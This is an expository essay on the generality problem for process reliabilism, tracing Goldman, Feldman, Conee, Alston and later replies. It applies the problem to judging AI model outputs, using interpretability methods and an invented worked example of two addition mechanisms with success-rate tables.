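# The generality problem for AI models: which mechanism determines whether an output is reliable

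## What reliabilism says, and why a process has many types

Reliabilism is a theory in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. According to its best-known form, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. But any such process belongs to many types at once, some more reliable than others, so the theory doesn't determine whether a particular belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts. The generality problem is the problem of finding a principled rule for choosing that type.

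Philosophers have worked on the generality problem since 1979, mostly with human belief in mind, but it also arises for AI models. Someone who wonders whether to trust a model's answer wants to know how reliable the process behind it is. They could describe that process as a model doing a certain task, as the running of an algorithm, or as activity in particular parts of a neural network. Each description can have its own success rate.

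### The theory in outline

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, developed reliabilism from examples. People regard beliefs that come from perception, memory and good reasoning as justified, and those that come from wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation as unjustified. The first three processes mostly lead to true beliefs, while the others lead to many false ones. Goldman proposed that this difference in reliability explains the difference in justification.

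On this view, how a belief was formed affects whether it is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who is justified in believing two claims from which a third follows. He believes the third only because he hopes it is true, so his belief is unjustified even though he had good grounds for it. Conversely, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, someone remembers a fact she read years ago in a good source but has forgotten the source. She cannot defend her belief if challenged, but it may still be justified, provided her memory is reliable.

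Reliability does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declined to say exactly how high the success rate must be because he considered the ordinary notion of justification vague on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the threshold must surely be well above one half. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who thinks he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away. Goldman explains this difference by the fact that beliefs based on quick, distant looks are wrong more often.

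### Tokens and types

A process token is one particular chain of events that produces one belief, at one time and place. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, uses the case of Jones, who comes to believe on 1 May 2007 that he has won the lottery. Because that chain of events happens only once, it makes no sense to ask how often it is right. A process type is a repeatable kind to which many tokens can belong, such as forming a belief by reading the local newspaper, so it can be right, say, 80% of the time. Jones's token can be reliable only in the sense that it belongs to a reliable type.

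The problem is that each token process belongs to many types. Jones was reading the local newspaper, but he was also just reading, and he was forming a belief on the first of May. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe the number of types as unlimited, because every property of the token gives another type. A summary on PhilPapers shows how the choice of type can change how justified a belief is. Someone believes that he is looking at a computer. His belief is moderately justified if the process is classed as visual perception, and highly justified if it is classed as visual perception under favourable conditions. It is impeccably justified if the type is visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time, assuming that this type yields just this one belief and the belief is true.

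Conee and Feldman call the type whose reliability determines whether a belief is justified "the relevant type", and they set conditions that a rule for finding it must meet. Olsson notes that it would be logically enough for a rule to find, for each token, a class of types that are either all reliable or all unreliable, so the rule need not always single out one type.

There is a separate question about which cases go into the count. Consider a man, blind from birth, whom surgery has given excellent eyesight. He wakes, sees a lifelike stuffed cat, takes it for a real one and dies of fright. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells this story.) His new eyesight produced one belief in his whole life and that belief was false, yet few would conclude that it was bad eyesight. It seems to matter what the process would have done in other circumstances, and then someone has to choose the circumstances.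 The set of cases over which one counts is the range of evaluation. With that in place, reliability is a fraction:

reliability of a type over a range = true outputs of the type in the range ÷ all outputs of the type in the range

Two people can agree on the type of a process and still get different figures for its reliability because they count over different ranges of cases. Conee and Feldman treat choosing the range as a second task for the reliabilist, and they point out that the generality problem remains whichever range is chosen.

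### Too narrow and too broad

Feldman (1985), in *Reliability and Justification*, named the problem with picking the most detailed type available and the problem with picking the broadest.

The single-case problem arises when a type is so narrow that it has only one member. Its success rate is then either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that one belief is true. Suppose Jones never opened the newspaper and merely guessed that he had won, and he had. The type "Jones's guess about the lottery on 1 May 2007" has a perfect record. A careful reader whom a misprint misleads gets a record of zero. Justification has collapsed into truth, and there is no room left for the justified false beliefs that Goldman wanted to allow. (Goldman himself remarked that this assumes reliability is a matter of actual frequency. Someone who also counts merely possible cases can give a type with one actual member a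 success rate between the extremes.)

The no-distinction problem arises at the other extreme, when the type is too broad. If the relevant type is reading, then a belief from the printed lottery results and a belief from the horoscope on the next page count as equally justified, though the first is plainly better justified. A usable rule has to pick a type between these extremes, and there are many to choose from.

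### The levels at which one can describe a network

Applying reliabilism to AI models means replacing beliefs with outputs and the nervous system with a network. This goes beyond Goldman, who limited his processes to events inside the believer's nervous system. It requires only that the model's outputs be true or false, not that the model believe anything.

Levels of analysis provide a new source of types. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to the models behind chatbots. The top level, which Marr confusingly named "computational", concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The middle level concerns the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs,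 and the representations it works on. The bottom level concerns how that procedure is physically realised.

Marr's own example was a cash register. Its task is addition, so arithmetic determines the right answer, and the total must not depend on the order in which the items are entered. To extend the example, one register might add column by column and carry, while another converts the prices to binary first. They do the same task by different algorithms. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a single algorithm can have several implementations, and either of these could run on brass gears or on a chip. Each step down the levels can therefore split one type into several, which may not be equally reliable.

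Even the top level leaves some choice about what the task is. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of human language, where one school takes the task to be structuring thought and another communication.

A neural network can usefully be described at four levels. The first is behaviour, meaning which outputs follow which inputs. The second is the algorithm, meaning the steps between input and output. The third is features and circuits. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that stands for something in the input or output, such as a colour or a language, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. The fourth is the weights, the learned numbers that determine how activity in one part of the network affects activity in the next. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a module whose activity matters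 to an output need not hold the capability in its own weights, because it may only bring together results computed earlier in the network.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. Ku and colleagues place the study of artificial neurons and circuits under physical realisation, while *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats the newer methods as a way of studying trained networks at the level of representations and algorithms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network. On their account, mechanisms contain other mechanisms, no level is more real than the others, and which level matters most depends largely on what the researcher is trying to do. This view is harder for a reliabilist to accept than for someone who wants explanations, because the reliabilist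 may get a different success rate at each level but has only one answer to assess.

Even without looking inside the model, we can find large differences in reliability. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text and the model's training consisted mainly of predicting text. The task, "count the letters", is the same in both cases, and an overall score for counting would hide the gap.

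### Looking inside, and intervening

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe its aim as finding the internal components that are causally responsible for a given behaviour. Some methods involve only observation. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's activity as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary, which helps because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In other methods, researchers change an internal state and observe the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces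 the activity at one point in the network with activity from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activity was enough to cause that shift in the Colosseum run.

Cirillo and colleagues did this with a network that classifies sounds. They stored its activity while it processed a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Then, while it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the activity of one module in its first processing block with the stored activity. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Doing the same to the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the answer. This is good evidence that those early modules carry information that decides between the two sounds, but it does not identify the algorithm the network uses. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*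 (2026) cites a warning from the researchers Heimersheim and Nanda that such results show a causal contribution in one particular set-up, but do not fully explain what the model computes.

### A worked example

The following case is invented, though researchers have studied how real models add. A model answers 1,000 questions of all sorts and gets 790 right. Of the 1,000 questions, 400 are sums, some short and some long, and the model gets 340 of them right. Its network has two mechanisms for addition, A and B, and uses exactly one of them for each sum.

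| | Short sums | Long sums | All sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 199 right of 200 | 20 right of 50 | 219 right of 250 |
| Mechanism B | 48 right of 50 | 73 right of 100 | 121 right of 150 |
| Both together | 247 right of 250 | 93 right of 150 | 340 right of 400 |

Suppose mechanism A produced a correct answer to a short sum. Suppose also that an answer deserves trust if its type is at least 90% reliable over these 1,000 cases.

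| Type to which the answer belongs | Right | Total | Reliability | Passes at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from this model | 790 | 1,000 | 79% | No |
| Sum | 340 | 400 | 85% | No |
| Sum done by mechanism A | 219 | 250 | 87.6% | No |
| Short sum | 247 | 250 | 98.8% | Yes |
| Short sum done by mechanism A | 199 | 200 | 99.5% | Yes |
| This very answer | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

Every row is about the same answer, but three true descriptions of how it was produced lead to one verdict and three lead to the opposite verdict.

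The bottom and top rows of the table show Feldman's two problems. The bottom row shows the single-case problem. The one short sum that mechanism A got wrong would score 0% there, but it would get the same score as the correct answer in every other row. The top row shows the no-distinction problem, since every answer the model produced gets 79%, whatever the question.

The rows between them are harder to judge. Taken alone, a description of the mechanism is less useful here than a description of the task, though one might expect the reverse because the mechanism is closer to what actually happened. Mechanism A's sums are right 87.6% of the time and mechanism B's 80.7%, a small difference. Short sums are right 98.8% of the time and long ones 62%. A's overall figure averages 99.5% on short sums and 40% on long ones, so relying on it to trust A's long sums would be a bad mistake. The mechanism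 does matter once the length is known, since B is right on 73% of long sums, compared with A's 40%.

Choosing the narrower type doesn't help either. The short sums include 50 that B did, and A's sums include 50 long ones, so neither type contains the other. We can combine them, as the fifth row does, but by the same reasoning we should then add the time of day, the exact digits, and so on until the type contains only a single case.

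The threshold also matters. At 75%, all six types pass, and by Olsson's point nobody would need to choose between them to say that the answer deserves trust. The choice would still matter to someone who wanted to know how much to trust it, since 79% reliability is very different from 99.5%.

The score for a single process type can change with the range of cases used to evaluate it. Mechanism A scores 87.6% because four fifths of the sums it handled were short. If the same mechanism handled equal numbers of short and long sums, and its success rate for each length stayed unchanged, it would score about 70%. On short sums alone, it would score 99.5%.

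Anyone could work out the rows for all answers, for sums and for short sums from just the questions and the model's answers. Working out the two rows that mention mechanism A requires evidence from inside the network to show that there are two mechanisms and which one handled each sum.

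## How the problem was set: Goldman, Feldman and Alston, 1979 to 1998

Goldman saw the generality problem in the same paper that proposed the theory. He defined a process as a functional operation that turns input states into output states. A memory process, for example, might start with the belief that Lincoln was born in 1809 and end, years later, with the same belief. Goldman thought that people ordinarily group such processes into broad types, but he admitted that he could not state the principles they follow.

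Goldman did suggest one restriction, that perhaps a relevant process must accept inputs with any content. He considered a process of inferring a claim whenever the Pope asserts it. If the Pope is infallible, the process never fails, yet Goldman thought we would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. The restriction excludes this process because it works only on beliefs about what the Pope has asserted. The restriction removes types that are narrow in subject matter, but not types that are narrow in other ways, such as seeing in poor light, and it leaves every broad type in place.

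Broad everyday types such as perception, memory and guesswork gave the theory its first appeal, but Conee and Feldman later showed that these types determine little about how justified a belief is. Brief and hasty scanning, one of Goldman's own examples, is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the backyard, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. A more detailed type, such as classifying by species a close, unobstructed object in bright sunlight, still produces beliefs that differ in how justified they are, because some viewers don't know the species and some are drunk. Grouping beliefs by how specific they are doesn't help either. "That is a giraffe" and "that is a crocodile" both name a species, but a nearby giraffe is obvious, while ordinary observers easily mistake a crocodile for an alligator.

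### From Feldman's objection to the narrowest cause

In *Reliability and Justification*, Feldman used his own belief that it was sunny that day as an example. The process token that produced it belonged to several types, including perceptual processes, visual processes, processes that occur on a Wednesday, and processes that lead to a true belief. Feldman found it intuitively clear that the reliability of the last two types has no bearing on whether he was justified, but reliabilism did not explain why.

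Some of his cases raise problems for more sensible types. Someone sees something on a distant hill and believes both that it is an animal and that it is a mountain goat. The eyes, the distance and the light are the same for both beliefs, yet the belief that it is an animal may well be better justified. A type defined only by the viewing circumstances therefore can't be right, however detailed it is. An umpire calling balls and strikes raises a similar difficulty, since some pitches are clear and others borderline. Two other critics, Alvin Plantinga and John Pollock, set a stricter requirement: a relevant type must contain no narrower type with a different success rate. This pushes the reliabilist towards ever narrower types and eventually leads to the single-case problem.

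Goldman tried again in his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. William Alston's *How to Think about Reliability* (1995) reports that Goldman conjectured there, "without full confidence", that the relevant type is "the narrowest type that is causally operative" in producing the belief. This rule excludes the fact that it is Wednesday, because the day of the week does not help cause the belief. It still distinguishes a good look at something from a poor one, because that difference affects what the person believes. In *Comment on Plantinga's "Epistemic Justification"* (1986), he added that reliabilists can meet the generality problem if they treat process types as purely psychological natural kinds, which make no reference to external objects or circumstances. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects real divisions in the world, as a biological species is supposed to, rather than someone's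 way of sorting things.

### One function behind each belief

Alston thought that Goldman had the beginnings of a solution in 1979 but did not use it. If a process is a function from inputs to outputs, then the function actually operating determines its type. Suppose someone looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree in front of her. Something in her mind responds to certain features of how the tree looks, perhaps the shape and colour of its leaves, and ignores others, such as the roughness of the bark. Alston called the mapping she actually uses "psychologically real", and his relevant type consists of all the belief formations that follow that mapping. He held that this function is something like the natural kind of a belief-forming process. The process belongs to many other types too, but the function is more fundamental to what it is, just as being human is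 more fundamental to a person than weighing more than ten pounds.

Goldman had left open whether reliability is a matter of actual frequency. Alston dealt with the single-case problem by treating reliability as a disposition, like elasticity, which a rubber band has even if nobody ever stretches it. On his view, a type's reliability depends on how often it would yield true beliefs over a wide range of situations of the sort people typically encounter.

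Alston held that how broad the functions are depends on how the mind is built. He found it plausible that one function handles all colours, because visual input maps systematically to colour belief. But dogs look so unlike one another that he saw no reason to posit a single dog-recognising function, and he thought a person probably has many. For most perceptual beliefs, he assumed that the functions are maximally specific, so that any difference in input that registers at all means a different function. He could therefore reply to Feldman's umpire example that clear and borderline pitches look different, so they involve different functions, which can have different success rates.

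A critic will object that the mind can be divided up in more than one way, so the same belief about the maple could come from a habit of forming beliefs about trees, or about plants. Alston replied that the output isn't open to choice, because the belief was in fact about a maple, and that on the input side there is a fact to discover. Suppose Sam believes that John will come to the party if he is well, and that John is well, and concludes that John will come. Sam may be following modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", or he may be disposed to draw this conclusion from any beliefs about John at all. One could find out by giving Sam other inferences, some with the form of modus ponens and some without, and looking for a consistent pattern. Alston thought that reliabilists would have to give up their theory if there were no facts of this kind.

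### The maple tree and three conditions on a solution

Conee and Feldman replied in 1998 with their own maple tree example. Smith, who can recognize common trees, looks out of a house window one sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. She clearly knows this. Her process token belongs to the type "visually initiated belief formation", which seems fairly reliable, and to the type "judging that a maple is near from a characteristically maple-like experience", which seems much more reliable. But it also belongs to the type "classifying by species a tree behind a solid obstruction", which is generally unreliable. This third type applies because the window pane is a solid obstruction, even though it is transparent.

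They set three conditions on any rule for finding the relevant type. One is that the rule must be principled. Someone who claims that "the suitable type of horse" wins races tells us nothing if he decides which horses were suitable after learning which ones won. A reliabilist likewise tells us nothing if she picks types case by case to match her intuitions. The rule may be vague or sensitive to context, but there has to be one.

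The verdicts must also be defensible, so the success rates of the chosen types should correspond plausibly to how justified the beliefs are. And the rule must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, so it can't bring in some other epistemic standard and call it a process. Conee and Feldman illustrate this with a sham theory that has just two process types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". Its verdicts might be good, but they come from judging the evidence, and the process types only label the result.

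Alston had deliberately set aside the condition about defensible verdicts, because he wanted to show that psychological facts pick out a type, whatever theory of justification resulted. Conee and Feldman remark that any rule that picks one type for each token will generate some reliabilist theory, and that most of these theories will be preposterous. That is a fair complaint about a theory of justification. Neither side discusses AI models. The condition would have to change for their outputs, because people have far fewer settled judgements about which of them are justified. A natural substitute would be to require that the success rate of the chosen type predict how often the model will be right in further cases of that type.

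### Kinds from several sciences

The word "generality" covers two choices. One is the level of description, such as whether to describe Smith's process in terms of chemistry or vision. The other is the breadth within a level, such as whether to count all her visual identifications of trees or only those of maples. Conee and Feldman don't separate the two, and their arguments are not equally strong for both.

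They first consider the proposal that the relevant type is the natural kind to which the process belongs. They reply that every belief-forming process falls under laws in several sciences at once. Forming a belief about a face, for example, is an electrochemical, organic, perceptual, visual and facial-recognition process. All of these types seem to be natural kinds, and they differ widely in reliability.

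This refutes the bare claim that each token has one natural kind, and it bears directly on the choice of level. Goldman and Alston had a reply, which was to admit only psychological kinds. The restriction was not arbitrary, because Goldman had argued in 1979 that justification seems to depend on how well a person deals with the stimulation that reaches her, which makes her information processing relevant rather than her chemistry. But the last three items on the list are all psychological kinds, so the restriction does not settle how broad the kind should be. It does not fully settle the level either, since psychologists can describe the problem a process solves or the procedure it uses. According to Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, James Beebe, who later proposed a statistical rule, complained that many of Conee and Feldman's example types are either vague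 about the problem and the procedure or too physical to be relevant.

The argument applies at least as strongly to neural networks, although nobody in this exchange was thinking about them. One run of a network can be described as an attempt at a task, as the execution of an algorithm, and as a very long series of multiplications and additions. The idea of a natural kind gives no reason to choose one of these descriptions over the others, and Goldman's reason for preferring psychology concerned people.

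### Boiling water

Alston's claim that only one function is operative fares worse than the restriction to psychology. Conee and Feldman grant that Smith responded to the shape of the leaves and not to the bark. That still leaves a whole series of functions, each of which contains the one before:

- from exactly this leaf shape to the belief that a maple is nearby
- from a variety of similar shapes to that belief
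- from many visible shapes to the belief that a maple, an oak or an elm is nearby, depending on the shape
- from shapes and other sensory cues together to beliefs of the same sort

Smith's disposition to respond to this leaf as she did is part of her broader disposition to classify trees, and her single response manifests both. To show that the same point applies outside minds, Conee and Feldman describe a pot of water coming to the boil at sea level. This event is a case of bringing water to a boil at sea-level pressure. It is also a case of bringing water to a boil, for which the temperature depends on the pressure, and of bringing a liquid to a boil, for which the temperature depends on the liquid as well. All three descriptions are true of the event, and it would be odd to insist that only one of them describes a physically real process.

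This argument is about breadth, since all the descriptions of the pot belong to the same everyday physics, and Alston's replies don't answer it. He could dismiss a habit of forming beliefs about trees in general because Smith's belief was about a maple, but the broader functions on Conee and Feldman's list also lead from this leaf to a belief about a maple, as well as from other leaves to other beliefs. Alston can't object that these functions have many possible outputs, because he accepted such a function for colours. The test he described for Sam can separate two rules only if they would give different answers in some further case. A narrow function and a broader one that contains it always give the same answer where both apply, so this kind of test can't show that only one of them is real.

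The choice of function matters whenever success rates differ. Suppose that 98 of every 100 beliefs Smith forms about maples are true, but only 70 of every 100 about elms. The function for maples is then 98% reliable, while the function for both trees, used equally often on each, is 84% reliable. Alston could reply that the broadest function is the real one and the narrower ones are parts of it. That rule would be principled, but it would give Smith's beliefs about maples and elms the same 84%, which is the no-distinction problem again.

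Conee and Feldman point out in a note that the same problem arises if we talk about mechanisms instead of types. When someone makes a visual judgement using only the contrast between black and white, the mechanism could be her whole visual system, the part sensitive to black and white, or only the portion of that part that was active. Anyone who proposed to trust a network's answer because of the circuit that produced it would face a similar choice between the whole network, the circuit, and whatever part of the circuit was active on that occasion.

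### The narrowest types

If many nested functions are operative, one can still pick the narrowest, as Goldman conjectured in 1986 and as Alston's talk of maximal specificity suggests. In Conee and Feldman's formulation of this rule, the relevant type contains all and only the tokens that share every causally contributing feature, from the input experience to the resulting belief. They concede that this gives each token exactly one type.

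Their first objection concerns necessary truths. Two tokens that share all their psychological causes presumably end in the same belief, so each of these narrow types can produce only one belief. If that belief is a mathematical theorem, it is always true, so the type is perfectly reliable however the person arrived at the belief. The same holds for a belief such as "someone believes something", which nobody can hold falsely. If the belief is necessarily false, the type is perfectly unreliable.

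Goldman had already given the counterexample to the 1986 rule in 1979, though he aimed it at a rival theory. He imagined a man named Nelson who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Goldman took it as obvious that Nelson's belief is unjustified, but under the 1986 rule it would be perfectly justified. Alston's remedy for the single-case problem doesn't work here, because it counts possible cases as well as actual ones, and a necessary truth is true in all of them.

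The objection is hard to avoid when each type has only one possible output. Broadening the inputs doesn't help, because a type that leads from any confused reasoning to Nelson's theorem still has a perfect record. The type has to allow different conclusions, some of them false, as the whole algorithms in Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* can. Conee and Feldman don't mention AI models, but the same problem arises when a model does sums, which are also necessary truths. A type whose only output is "17 + 25 = 42" is perfectly reliable whether the network added or guessed.

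The narrowest type also causes trouble for beliefs that could have been false. Jones believes that a tree is a beech because he has noticed features that only beeches have, though he may know nothing about beeches. In ordinary situations nothing else has exactly those features, so the narrowest type is perfectly reliable, and a lucky guess counts as just as reliable as an expert's judgement.

In a further version, Smith and Jones both look at an elm leaf with a distinctive number of tiny notches around its edge. Smith recognises it. Jones has decided, for no reason, that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches, divides by his "tree number", six, to get nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. The narrowest types do differ here, because Jones's causal chain includes a division and Smith's does not, but both types are 100% reliable.

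The numerologist is a weaker counterexample than Nelson. Goldman's 1979 theory counted the output of a process that starts from other beliefs as justified only if those beliefs were justified. Jones has no justification for his belief about the magic number, so his conclusion would be unjustified however one typed his arithmetic. Conee and Feldman reply in a note that nearly all adult beliefs depend on others, and that reliabilists would still need a rule for typing the processes that connect them. That is true, but it doesn't make this example any stronger. The man who guesses "beech" is harder to handle because he might respond to the features for no reason, in which case no earlier belief could make his guess unjustified. *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues more generally that rules based only on a token's causal features give wrong verdicts,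 and that a correct rule must also depend on its modal properties, meaning facts about what could or would have happened.

The numerologist example bears on the choice of level. A record of which leaves lead to which verdicts would show no difference between Smith and Jones on elm leaves like this one, so telling them apart requires a description of the steps in between. Conee and Feldman say that process reliabilism is supposed to make just this sort of difference matter. Yet describing the steps isn't enough, because Jones still counts as perfectly reliable until the type is broad enough to include the magic numbers he would invent for other trees.

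### The best explanation

The last scientific proposal grew out of a suggestion by Ralph Baergen about the goat on the hill. In David Marr's theory of vision, the visual system compares a model of the seen object with a sort of catalogue of categories, from rough to fine. Baergen proposed that the belief that the object is an animal and the belief that it is a goat therefore come from different processes, and that the process behind the rougher belief is probably more reliable. Conee and Feldman turn this into a general rule that the relevant type is the psychological kind that appears in the best psychological explanation of the belief.

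They object that a rough classification isn't always better justified. Jones may be well trained in recognising elms but have only a shaky grasp of what deciduous trees look like, and not realise that all elms are deciduous. His belief that the tree is an elm is then better justified than his belief that it is deciduous. This refutes a rule based on the generality of the belief, but it is a weaker objection to the appeal to explanation, since a good explanation of Jones's beliefs would presumably include his training.

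Their more serious objection is that there may be no single best explanation. How broad an explanation should be depends on its purpose, as with the boiling water. The right level of explanation also depends on purpose, since a neurologist and a teacher may want different accounts of the same mistake. A reliabilist could answer that her purpose is to explain how often beliefs formed in this way are true. Goldman allowed himself the terms "truth" and "frequency", so this answer would not add a new standard. But a more detailed description will often serve her purpose better, which leads back towards the single-case problem.

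Conee and Feldman also reject appeals to the context in which someone attributes knowledge, and they conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless "in the absence of a brand new idea about relevant types". They argue by elimination, so the strength of their case depends on how complete their list of candidates is. The 2016 dissertation adds that if reliabilists must supply a theory of relevant types, so must defenders of almost every competing theory.

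## Answers from context, evidence and ordinary speech, 1995 to 2019

Most of the rules that Conee and Feldman rejected identified the relevant type by the part of the mind that produced the belief. Other philosophers have identified it by the question a speaker is asking, the evidence behind the belief, or the words people ordinarily use for what the believer did. Applying these replies takes little or no knowledge of the mechanism, which would help anyone who has to judge a neural network from the outside.

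### Letting the context choose

Mark Heller argued in 1995 that critics were unreasonable to demand a general principle about types from reliabilists. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) describes his example of a car that almost always starts when its owner turns the key. This morning's start belongs to many types, such as starting in normal conditions and starting in the morning, but people can tell this car from an unreliable one without such a principle. Heller thought that context determines what "reliable" applies to, much as it determines what height counts as "tall" or which cat "the cat" refers to. Suppose Ravonda looks through a window and comes to believe that a postal worker is outside her front door. If the people discussing her belief agree that conditions are normal, "the process that produced her belief" means something like seeing a postal-worker-shaped object in normal conditions.

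Conee and Feldman accept that context sometimes settles which type of process a speaker means. In their example, Jones says that he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. If he jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But few conversations about knowledge include such a list. When Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may not be thinking about processes at all, and his remark still seems plainly true.

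Speakers can also be wrong about what happened. Jones sees Smith glimpse a bird in poor light and concludes that she doesn't know its species, but in fact she recognised its song. Smith's process doesn't belong to the type Jones has in mind, so that type's reliability has no bearing on her belief. This is a serious problem for Heller, because if the facts about Smith can override what the speakers have in mind, then something other than the conversation determines the type.

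*Reliabilism and Relativism* proposes replacing the conversation with the evaluator's purpose. The relevant type is the one that best explains the belief for that purpose, whether or not anyone has thought of it. After a crash at a busy roundabout, for example, a jury needs to know about the driver's impatience, while a transport planner needs to know about the traffic. This handles the birdsong case, but the same belief can now be justified relative to one purpose and unjustified relative to another. The paper also denies that there is always a function from the context to the best explanation. In Ravonda's case the purpose is simply to evaluate her belief. Everyone in this debate shares that purpose, and it doesn't obviously favour "in normal conditions" over a narrower description.

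Klemens Kappel went further in 2006. According to Olsson, Kappel argued that no facts determine a relevant type and that reliabilists can accept this.

### Keeping every type

In 2003 Mark Wunderlich proposed that reliabilists stop looking for a single type. On his view, called vector reliability, every type a process belongs to helps determine how justified the belief is. Each belief therefore has a list of reliabilities, one for each type, and we compare beliefs by comparing their lists. The invented model with two mechanisms for addition shows how this might work.

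| Type | Short sum by A | Short sum by B | Long sum by A | Long sum by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer from the model | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Any sum | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Sum by the same mechanism | 87.6% | 80.7% | 87.6% | 80.7% |
| Sum of the same length | 98.8% | 98.8% | 62% | 62% |
| Same mechanism and length | 99.5% | 96% | 40% | 73% |

The simplest way to compare two lists is to prefer an answer if none of its figures is lower than the other's and at least one is higher. By this rule, A's short sums deserve more trust than B's, and nobody has to choose a type. The rule can't rank the long sums, because A has the higher figure in the third row and B has the higher figure in the fifth. Anyone deciding which long sum to trust would go by the fifth row, but they would have to give that row more weight, and the list contains no basis for doing so. Wunderlich explored several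 ways of combining the figures but didn't defend any of them, and deciding how much weight each type gets is very close to deciding which types are relevant.

A complete list would also include the type whose only member is this answer, which raises the single-case problem. Under the simple comparison, a false answer could then never do as well as a true one, however good the method that produced it.

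### Believing something on the basis of evidence

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that if someone believes a claim p on the basis of evidence e, the relevant type is "believing that p on the basis of e". Smith's type would be believing that there is a maple nearby on the basis of a certain visual experience, and its reliability is the share of such beliefs that are true.

Comesaña argued that his opponents, Conee and Feldman, also need the idea of a belief's basis. They are evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. But someone can have good evidence for a claim and believe it for another reason, like Arthur, who believed it only because he hoped it was true. So evidentialists must also say when a belief is well-founded, meaning held on the basis of good evidence. Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, quotes Comesaña's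 claim that characterising well-foundedness raises what is intuitively the generality problem again. If evidentialists can use the idea of a basis, so can reliabilists. The rule also doesn't presuppose an evidential standard, because it mentions the evidence without requiring it to be good.

Lyons objects that this is no longer process reliabilism, because the rule ignores how the system gets from e to p and how well the same mechanism does with other claims. He calls it a kind of indicator reliabilism, since a belief's reliability depends on whether the evidence is a good sign that the belief is true. The numerologist who divides the notches on an elm leaf by six illustrates the problem, although Conee and Feldman used him against a different rule. He and the expert both believe "elm" on the basis of the same notches, which only elms have, so both beliefs count as perfectly reliable. Adding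 the numerologist's belief in a magic number to his evidence wouldn't help, because people who have that belief and see those notches are still always looking at an elm.

Matheson's *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* also examines the proposal critically. One difficulty concerns claims that are always true, which also caused trouble for the rule that picks the narrowest type. Someone who believes a fortune-teller's claim that gravity weakens with the square of the distance would count as justified, just as Goldman's Nelson did.

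Jeffrey Tolly revised the idea in 2019, as a condition on knowledge rather than on justification. He requires a process to be reliable under several descriptions of the claim and the evidence, from the exact pair to gradually broader ones. Suppose someone is excellent at recognising one shade, red 14, and terrible at every other shade. Her belief that something is red 14 passes Comesaña's test but fails Tolly's, because her record is poor when the process is described more broadly, as judging a shade by how it looks.

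How far the descriptions may broaden depends on which other judgements count as similar to the actual one. Jim identifies an object as orange 47, but he always gets violet shades wrong. Tolly thinks this weakness prevents him from knowing the orange object's shade on a planet where 80% of things are violet, but need not do so where few things are. Tolly leaves the measure of similarity largely unspecified, and replies that philosophers rely on unanalysed similarity elsewhere, such as when they treat beliefs as dispositions. That is true, but it leaves open how broad the description should be, and here that choice decides the verdict. The woman knows if only judgements about red 14 are similar enough, but not if judgements about other reds count too.

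### What people ordinarily call it

Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, makes the dispute empirical. He reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that people who watch someone form a belief will agree about whether it is justified, but disagree about whether the process was reliable unless somebody mentions a type of process. Olsson expects them to agree about both.

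Olsson's reason comes from the psychology of categories. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found in 1976 that people tend to call a chair a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". "Chair" is much more informative than "furniture", and "kitchen chair" adds little to it. Psychologists call this middle level of description the basic level. It gives a lot of information for little effort. Olsson suggests that "seeing" has the same advantage over "perceiving" and "seeing clearly". If Wilma is looking at a tree in broad daylight, most people will think of her as seeing a tree and judge the process reliable.

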